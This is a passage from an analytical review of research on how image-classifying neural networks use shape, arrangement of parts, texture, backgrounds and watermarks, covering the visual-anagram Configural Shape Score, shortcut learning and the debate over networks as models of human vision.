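The networks learned parts of these tasks when all their weights could change, but what they learned transferred poorly. In the first task, they were near chance on new shapes. In the second, they reached 74 per cent, and about 66 per cent on new kinds of figure, but follow-up tests indicated that they weren't using enclosure. In the third, they succeeded with polygons of three to five sides but fell to chance with six to ten. People learned all three relations from relatively few examples and easily applied them to new images.

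AlexNet scored near chance on the first task when only its last layer could change, but it could encode both shapes and still fail this way. Suppose one unit is +1 if the left outline is shape A and −1 if it is shape B, and a second unit does the same for the right outline. The shapes match when the product of the two units is +1, but a last layer can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum gives that product. The poor transfer after full retraining is better evidence of a limit because it doesn't have this problem.

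The limit may matter less for recognising a wolf, though. Sameness is an abstract relation that can hold between any two shapes, while the position of a wolf's ears above its muzzle is a concrete pattern that a filter could learn. Baker and colleagues themselves say that convolutional networks are good at concrete relations. For example, *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* measured how much a face-recognition network's activations changed when either the features of a face or their placement was altered. According to the paper, the position of the windows hardly helps to classify a house, but the position of the eyes and mouth is an important part of how people perceive a face.

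### Painting two animals at once

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in the current image and removing some of it, with a text prompt steering the estimate. Doshi and colleagues adapted a method by Geng, Park and Owens that steers one image towards two prompts. To paint a wolf that can be rearranged into an elephant, the program repeats four steps:

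1. It estimates the noise in the current image, using the prompt for a wolf.
2. It rearranges the image's 16 pieces into the second order and estimates the noise again, using the prompt for an elephant.
3. It puts the second estimate back into the first order and adds it to the first estimate.
4. It removes some of this combined noise.

With z for the current image, ε for the estimated noise, Π for the rearrangement and Π⁻¹ for its reverse,

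combined noise = ε(z, wolf) + Π⁻¹[ε(Π(z), elephant)]

Each round adjusts every piece towards fitting both animals. One dark curve might form the wolf's back in the first arrangement and part of the elephant's trunk in the second. The prompts ask for black paint on a grey background, so neither animal has its natural fur or skin.

The finished image is 256 pixels wide, and each piece is 64. Doshi and colleagues used nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. They paired each animal with each of the other eight, which gave 72 pairs, or 144 images.

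### The Configural Shape Score

For each image, the network's answer is whichever of the nine animals gets the highest score. A pair counts only if both answers are correct:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both images correct / all pairs

A network that guessed at random would get both images right in 1 of 81 pairs (1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2 per cent). A network that only added up evidence from separate pieces would score zero, because it would compute the same total for both images and so give the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them. This would be true even if it classified half of the 144 images correctly.

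Shape bias is easier to inflate than the Configural Shape Score, because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. The Configural Shape Score divides by the total number of pairs, so it rises only if the network gets more pairs right.

Doshi and colleagues say that suppressing texture alone cannot raise the score. This is true of a network that has no information about arrangement, but not of every network. Let S be +1 when the pieces are in the wolf's order and −1 when they are in the elephant's. Let T be +1 in both images, because the pieces look slightly more like parts of a wolf:

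| The network computes | Wolf's order | Elephant's order | Does the pair count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3T | 3 (wolf) | 3 (wolf) | No |
| 0.5T | 0.5 (wolf) | 0.5 (wolf) | No |
| S + 3T | 4 (wolf) | 2 (wolf) | No |
| S + 0.5T | 1.5 (wolf) | −0.5 (elephant) | Yes |

Reducing the weight on T helps the third network but not the first, which lacks S. A low score can therefore mean that a network either doesn't compute the arrangement or gives it too little weight.

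### From BagNets to SigLIP

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. These are some of the scores, with the number of pairs they correspond to:

| Network | Training | Pairs correct, of 72 | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2 | 2.8 |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 4 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 | 23.6 |
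| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 44 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8 |

(The last four are vision transformers.)

People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by noise, and chose among nine icons. Doshi and colleagues show the human score only as a line on a graph, and say the best networks approach it.

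The BagNets help test whether a network could tell the arrangements apart from the seams alone. Moving the pieces creates new patterns where they meet, and a network might learn something from these without relating distant parts. BagNets can detect what lies across a seam, but only within 33 pixels, and they score close to chance. BagNet-33 still gets four pairs, compared with the one expected from guessing. It may have benefited from cropping as well as from the seams. The program crops each image to its central 224 pixels, which removes almost a quarter of the area, all from the pieces at the edge, so the two images in a pair no longer have exactly the same content.

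These leaks are evidently too small to explain ResNet-50's 12 pairs, so the network must use some arrangement on a scale larger than 33 pixels. This counts against the 2018 conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape. But the arrangement need not be that of the whole animal, since a region 100 pixels wide can include parts of four pieces, perhaps enough for a complete face.

The two ViT-B/16 networks have similar ImageNet accuracy, 76.4 per cent for the one trained on labels and 75.0 per cent for SigLIP, but SigLIP gets more than three times as many anagram pairs right. ImageNet accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well a network handles arrangement.

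Part of the gap may come from familiarity with paintings. SigLIP learned from captioned pictures, which presumably include many paintings and drawings, while the other network learned from photographs. The score also magnifies differences in recognition because it requires two correct answers. If a network's errors on the two images were independent, an accuracy of 49 per cent on single images would give a score of about 24 per cent, and an accuracy of 88 per cent would give about 78. Doshi and colleagues respond to the general worry about unfamiliar images by pointing out that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram images. This shows that the painted style doesn't entirely prevent recognition, but a network that ignored arrangement could also get up to half of the single images right.

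### More shape bias, hardly more sensitivity to arrangement

Training on repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias, but Doshi and colleagues found that it improved the network's anagram score little or not at all. If the training had taught the network global shape, the score should have risen much more. Adversarial training gave the same result. Stronger attacks raised shape bias, but the anagram score stayed about the same. Sparse activation, which passes only the strongest responses in each layer to the next, also gave this result.

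An earlier test with photographs had found much the same, so the result doesn't depend on paintings. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, compared a network's activations for a photograph with those for altered copies. Their index is the average similarity after the object is shifted, turned or resized, minus the similarity after the picture is cut into tiles and shuffled. A perfect score is 1, for a network whose activations ignore the first kind of change and respond fully to the second. These are the changes with each kind of training, on scales where 1 is the maximum:

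| Training | Change in shape bias | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted images (ResNet-50) | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| Adversarial (ResNet-50) | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| Sparse activation | +0.468 | −0.05 |

The index also has a weakness, since a network can score lower for failing to tolerate rotation, which has little to do with how it combines parts. But the two tests use different images and measurements, and both indicate that a network can come to prefer shape without becoming much more sensitive to arrangement. The retrained ResNet-50 probably relies more on local shape, or less on texture. In a further analysis that supports this, Doshi and colleagues traced the network's answers back to the pixels and found that the influential regions were often small fragments with a lot of texture, not the whole object.

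When the texture in cue-conflict images was removed from the background, so that it covered only the object, shape bias rose substantially across the 86 networks, about as much as it had after training on repainted images. The networks had not changed, so this supports the objection that background texture accounts for part of the original preference for texture.

Across all 86 networks, the anagram score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. The measure of shape bias in this comparison also falls when a network recognises few shapes. The correlation is compatible with the training results. Large networks trained on many pictures may do well on both tests, while a change that raises only shape bias leaves the anagram score unchanged.

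The influence may be stronger in the other direction. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that training networks to join fragments of contour gave them a high shape bias. Joining fragments differs from relating an animal's parts, but both require information from separate places.

### Where DINOv2 combines the parts

A vision transformer allows a direct test of whether distant parts of an image matter, because its patches exchange information only through attention. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and processes them in a series of blocks. In every block, each patch receives information from the others. A separate unit, the class token, summarizes the image for the classifier.

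Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counting horizontal and vertical steps. In the other, it could attend only to patches farther away. The class token could still attend to everything. They then measured how much the class token changed and how many anagrams the network still classified correctly.

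Limiting attention to nearby patches changed the class token and lowered the score substantially, mostly in the middle blocks. Limiting it to distant patches had little effect in any block. Doshi and colleagues infer that early blocks process patches fairly locally, middle blocks reinterpret them using distant patches, and late blocks gather the results. A window extending two patches in each direction is 70 pixels wide, about the width of one anagram piece, so the middle blocks seem to combine information from different pieces.

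However, the first restriction is much more severe than the second. Only 13 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself, so the first condition excludes 243 of 256 patches and the second excludes 13. Some of the damage may come from losing so many patches, regardless of their distance. Leaving each patch 13 randomly chosen distant patches would be a fairer comparison. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels is a partial control. The same restriction disturbed its class token less, so the damage depends on how a network uses distant patches and not only on how many it loses. Doshi and colleagues' claim that long-range attention is sufficient goes too far, because all the other blocks could still use nearby patches.

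In four sizes of DINOv2, they also restricted attention to nearby patches in all the blocks before a given point, or in all the blocks after it. The final class token changed most when the restriction included the middle blocks, and later blocks could not make up for the loss. A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that high-scoring networks also preserve information about position into deeper layers, which they would need to relate one part to another.

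ResNet-50 has no attention to restrict, so to compare more networks, Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a network's activations were for different pairs of images. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces were more alike than two wolves made of different pieces, but this reversed in the late layers. In ResNet-50, the shared pieces mattered more than the animal in every layer, and the animal had only a slight effect at the end. This fits ResNet-50's low anagram score, although a probe might still find information about arrangement in a few units.

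### Training goal or position code

Doshi and colleagues think that high scores come mainly from training that requires agreement between parts and wholes. DINOv2 trains a network that is given small crops of a picture to match the output of another that is given larger crops. Training with captions may do something similar, because a random crop has to match a description of the whole picture. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a network could match an elephant's ear to the whole elephant just by recognising the ear. Ordinary training can reward local cues in the same way when small crops are labelled "elephant".

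The results in the 2026 follow-up also show a large effect that doesn't involve the training goal. The standard ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each position in the image, scored 23.6 per cent. Versions in which attention depends on the distance and direction between two patches scored between 38.9 and 52.8 per cent, though they also learned from labels. Unless the versions also differed in their training recipes, the way a network represents position can more than double its score. The follow-up's statement that vision transformers trained with labels "fail" is therefore too broad.

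### One generator and nine animals

All the anagrams come from one diffusion model, and Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that its tendencies may limit the kinds of arrangement they could test. They later made 1,440 pairs, twenty times the original 72, and the 86 networks' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the particular pairs in the first set, but a larger set made in the same way can't show whether another generator, or photographs, would give the same ranking.

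The nine categories are all animals, which may make arrangement unusually important. In the 2018 silhouettes, artefacts often had one telltale part, while animals differed more in their proportions. Networks that fail to use arrangement to tell a wolf from an elephant may seldom need it to identify an artefact such as a trombone. Doshi and colleagues also note that they tested whole objects, not how a network represents their parts.

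The anagram score predicts other abilities better than shape bias does. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy pictures was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and the difference was similar or larger in three other tests. This makes sensitivity to arrangement a better candidate than shape bias for explaining robustness. But the 86 networks range from AlexNet to very large transformers, and more capable networks may simply do better on both noisy pictures and anagrams. To find out whether sensitivity to arrangement itself improves robustness, researchers would have to raise one network's anagram score while keeping its architecture and the variety of its training pictures the same.

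## Backgrounds, watermarks and the general idea of a shortcut

Doshi and colleagues painted their animals on plain grey, and most of the silhouettes and outlines in earlier tests had plain white backgrounds. In an ordinary photograph, the background can also help predict the label. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much networks use it.

### Objects on swapped backgrounds

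Xiao and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs of each. A program cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Pasting can make an object harder to recognise, so they compared two pasted versions, one with a background from the same class and one with a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy shows how much the background's class matters. They also made background-only pictures by covering each object with copies of a strip of its surroundings.

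These are the results for two ResNet-50s, in per cent. Guessing would give 11 per cent.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background alone | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The ImageNet network uses backgrounds, but the effect is 6 points, less than half the effect in the network trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues suspected that finer classes or more training images might explain the smaller effect, but neither accounted for much of the difference.

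Two larger figures in the paper are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class, but this is a worst case over many backgrounds. If each of 1,000 backgrounds independently made the network misclassify only 0.2 per cent of objects, about 86 per cent of objects would still have at least one that worked. But some backgrounds were much more effective than that. The most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52 per cent of the other objects.

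They also report that a network trained on the nine classes classified 35 per cent of photographs correctly when they were intact but not when the object was on a random background. They say the network needs the background to classify these photographs, which is too strong, because some of the errors must come from cutting and pasting. The ImageNet network lost 14 points even when the new background came from the right class. A random background can also mislead a network that would have classified the object correctly with no background at all.

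More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but swapped backgrounds also misled them less. Training on objects with random backgrounds further reduced dependence on backgrounds. It raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 newer and older networks, including vision transformers and CLIP, on objects placed on backgrounds from increasingly different classes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the most different backgrounds than on the most similar ones. Removing the background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Six of the networks correctly classified an average of 13.3 per cent of backgrounds with no object in them, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

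Some of that 13.3 per cent may come from how Bersch and colleagues removed the objects. They used a neural network to fill the holes, with people supervising, whereas Xiao and colleagues had avoided such methods because a network might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The measure of difference between classes came from the final layers of ten ImageNet classifiers, so it reflects what such networks treat as similar. When Bersch and colleagues used the meanings of the class names instead, accuracy did not follow the same pattern.

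### A watermark that predicts "carton"

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that none of the carton photographs in the validation set have one. ResNet-50 classified only 48 per cent of those validation photographs correctly, compared with 76 per cent across all classes.

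To test whether the watermark was responsible, they put a transparent one in the middle of every validation photograph. It repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", so its content did not match the original watermarks. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Network | Training images | All classes | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 | Repainted ImageNet | −17.3 | +52 |
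| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions | −4.4 | +12 |

The rise for cartons is the clearest evidence, because a watermark covering part of a carton should make the carton harder to recognise. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a rise of 40 percentage points means 20 more correct answers.

In the ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy across all classes fell by 26.7 points, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The watermark may also have lowered accuracy by hiding parts of the objects or raising the scores of other classes.

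In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found that written characters in an image affect the scores of many classes. They added random strings of Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters, or of digits, to 998 images and recorded how the class scores of 20 networks changed. The Latin characters mainly raised the scores of classes that normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The Chinese characters had a much stronger effect, including on "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them, though a change in score does not necessarily change the predicted class.

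Larger training sets haven't removed this shortcut. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a dataset of captioned web images that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP. All the CLIP models they tested recognised cartons better when the watermark was present.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues named their paper after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. To study the effect with known cues, they built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures with 8,000 training images. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time, so a city car usually appears somewhere like an alley, next to something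 like a fire hydrant.

They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and several with a method called DI, which uses labels for the shortcuts to reduce their influence. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in points, when one or both cues did not match the car:

| Shortcuts labelled | Accuracy on the usual mix (%) | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
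| Background | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Suppressing either the background or the object more than doubled the loss when the other was wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on the other. But the loss when both cues were wrong became much smaller, which would be surprising if the network had simply shifted its reliance from one to the other.

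Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an explanation that covers both results. Suppose a network adds 2 points for the car itself, 2 for the background and 3 for the object. It subtracts the points for a cue that doesn't match the car, and its answer is right if the total is positive. The last column gives the totals after training has removed only the background's influence:

| Image | Before | After |
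|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong background | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong object | 1 | −1 |
| Both wrong | −3 | −1 |

The network now fails on cars with the wrong object. The object still counts for 3 points, but a matching background no longer helps the car outweigh it. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. However, the worst total has improved from −3 to −1.

Alavi proves this for a simple linear model and reports that deep networks behaved as predicted. The networks in UrbanCars may also have given the remaining cue more weight, but a larger loss of accuracy isn't enough to show that they did.

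The evidence from ImageNet itself is weaker and doesn't clearly show that suppressing texture makes networks rely more on watermarks or backgrounds. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's final layer on repainted images, the watermark's benefit to cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three photographs. The effect of swapped backgrounds rose from 5.2 to 5.7 points. In the earlier table, training the whole network on repainted images increased the watermark's benefit to cartons but reduced the overall damage from the watermark.

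### Many rules fit the same photographs

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test images but fails where the intended rule would still work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea by narrowing down the possible rules. Most don't even fit the training images. Some do but fail on new images of the same kind, which benchmarks normally use for testing. Fewer rules work on both, and only some of those still work when conditions change.

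They mention a network that failed to recognise cows away from grass. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and every training photograph shows cows on grass or camels on sand. Here are five rules it could learn, with their accuracy in per cent:

| Rule | Training photographs | New photographs of the same kind | Cows on sand, camels on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "cow" | 50 | 50 | 50 |
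| Memorise the training photographs, otherwise guess | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Answer "cow" if there is grass | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer "cow" if there is cow hide | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer "cow" if there is a cow's outline | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last three rules fit the training labels equally well. Swapping the backgrounds shows whether a network relies on the grass, but not whether it relies on the hide or the outline. An experimenter can separate those two with something like a cow's outline filled with camel hair.

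A network can pass the swapped test and still use grass. Let H be +1 for cow hide and −1 for camel hair, and let G be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A network that answers "cow" when 2H + G is positive and "camel" when it is negative gets every photograph in the table right. But if a cow is too far away for its hide to be visible, H is 0 and the answer depends only on the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns more generally that avoiding known shortcuts does not show that a network uses meaningful features.

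The rule a network learns depends partly on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched class. They say a convolutional network would not have learned this shortcut, because convolution makes location harder to use.

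The usual measure of error also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that predicts the label, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. This fits well with Hermann and Lampinen's binary-string experiment, in which a network relied more on an easy feature even when a harder one predicted the label better.

Whether cow hide counts as a shortcut depends on the intended rule and on the test. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) decomposed pictures into waves, from coarse to fine. For some ImageNet classes, a network needed only about 5 per cent of the waves to recognise the object, and these mostly corresponded to textures. Relying on them could work well on altered images that kept their texture, but it hurt performance on sketches and cartoons.

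### From equal accuracy to equal strategy

The belief that networks recognise objects by shape had some direct support from silhouettes and pictures of what units respond to. It also drew on a more general argument:

1. People recognise objects mainly by shape.
2. The network classifies photographs about as accurately as people do.
3. Therefore the network recognises objects mainly by shape.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if we also assume that any system this accurate on these photographs must use the same cues as people. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption" and say that researchers often make it without noticing.

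BagNet-33 classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly without relating distant parts of an object. This is strong evidence that cues other than shape are good enough for the task, which weakens the case for the assumption.

The error is hard to detect with ordinary photographs because their cues usually agree. Suppose the outline and the surface indicate the same class in 99 of 100 test photographs. A network that uses only outlines and one that uses only surfaces will give the same answers on those 99, so their accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would measure each accuracy more precisely but wouldn't help tell the networks apart.

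Psychologists who study animals have met the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint. (The source is a personal communication, not a published experiment.) Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend a version of Morgan's Canon, a 1903 rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one can explain its behaviour. Their version is that researchers should not infer a high-level ability in a network when a shortcut adequately explains its behaviour.

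This is good advice about which explanation to test first, but it is not evidence that the simpler explanation is true. In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues cite the BagNets to support their claim that ImageNet networks seem to rely mostly on "counting texture patches". But the BagNets show only that local patches are enough for the task, and later tests with visual anagrams showed that ResNet-50 also uses some information about how the patches are arranged.

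### The dispute over networks as models of human vision

The same gap in reasoning matters for neuroscience, where many researchers use these networks as models of how people see. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues challenged this practice in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, published online in 2022. They identify three main findings behind the claim that deep networks are the best models of biological vision: the networks classify photographs more accurately than other models, and they better predict both brain activity and people's errors.

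Bowers and colleagues object that comparisons between networks and brains mostly use image sets that don't vary one feature at a time. A model can then predict the brain's responses well for the wrong reason. Suppose a group of neurons responds to a cat's outline and a unit in a network responds to cat fur. On ordinary photographs of cats and elephants, the two responses would rise and fall together, so the unit would predict the neurons almost perfectly. On a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the prediction would fail because only the neurons would respond. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to build models that explain the results of controlled experiments, including decades of findings from psychology, instead of competing for the best prediction scores.

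The CORnet networks give some support to this objection, since the one that best matched measurements of brains and behaviour still preferred texture.

The journal published 29 commentaries, which disagreed more about the remedy than about the failures. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that networks often match human accuracy using different strategies. They add that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, and recommend changing the training data and learning algorithms. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, also want to keep deep learning, but with tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Slagter (2023) argues that models should treat perception as an active process guided from the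 top down.

A group that includes Martin Schrimpf was more critical, objecting that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering alternatives and avoid the public platforms that compare models with brains and behaviour. This is a fair complaint if the question is which existing model is best. It doesn't answer the objection about correlated cues, because the best available predictor can still use the wrong features. The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, since a public platform could include controlled experiments. The cue-conflict images already serve as a benchmark of this kind.

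Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied with a paper titled *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. The texture experiments support this view, because the same ResNet-50 architecture can prefer either texture or shape depending on its training. The failure or success of one trained network therefore can't refute or confirm all networks as models, so researchers still have to say which network they propose and test that one.

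In their response, Bowers and colleagues complain that the field emphasises successful predictions and plays down failures, when the purpose of a model should be to explain. They deny that they want to abandon deep networks.

### Tests that make networks look less human

Controlled experiments can mislead too, if the conditions favour one side. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a system may have an ability but fail a test of it because something prevents the system from showing it. VGG-16's poor results on line drawings seem to be an example, since retraining only its later layers removed most of the errors.

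Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, re-examined a seemingly well-established difference in how people and networks recognise cropped photographs. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. Cropping slightly more made people's accuracy collapse, while a network's accuracy changed much less. But the researchers had chosen those crops by testing people, so there was no reason to expect the network to have the same limit. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, cropping slightly more made its accuracy collapse in much the same way.

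An unfair test can also underestimate people. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) examined distorted speech that machines could transcribe but people reportedly heard as noise. People usually couldn't write down the words, but they could often tell the recordings from similar noises without speech, and could solve simple sums spoken in them. The scrambled violin in the silhouette experiment raises a similar problem, because people can recognise the parts without giving the name the test counts as correct.

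Funke and colleagues also warn against assuming that a mechanism that works is the only one possible. Earlier work had suggested that networks need feedback connections to judge whether two shapes are the same, because networks without them had done badly. Funke and colleagues showed that feedback is not necessary for high accuracy on such tasks by training a ResNet-50, which has none, to achieve it. High accuracy may not mean that a network has learned sameness itself, since the networks that Baker and colleagues trained to compare outlines were near chance when the shapes were new.
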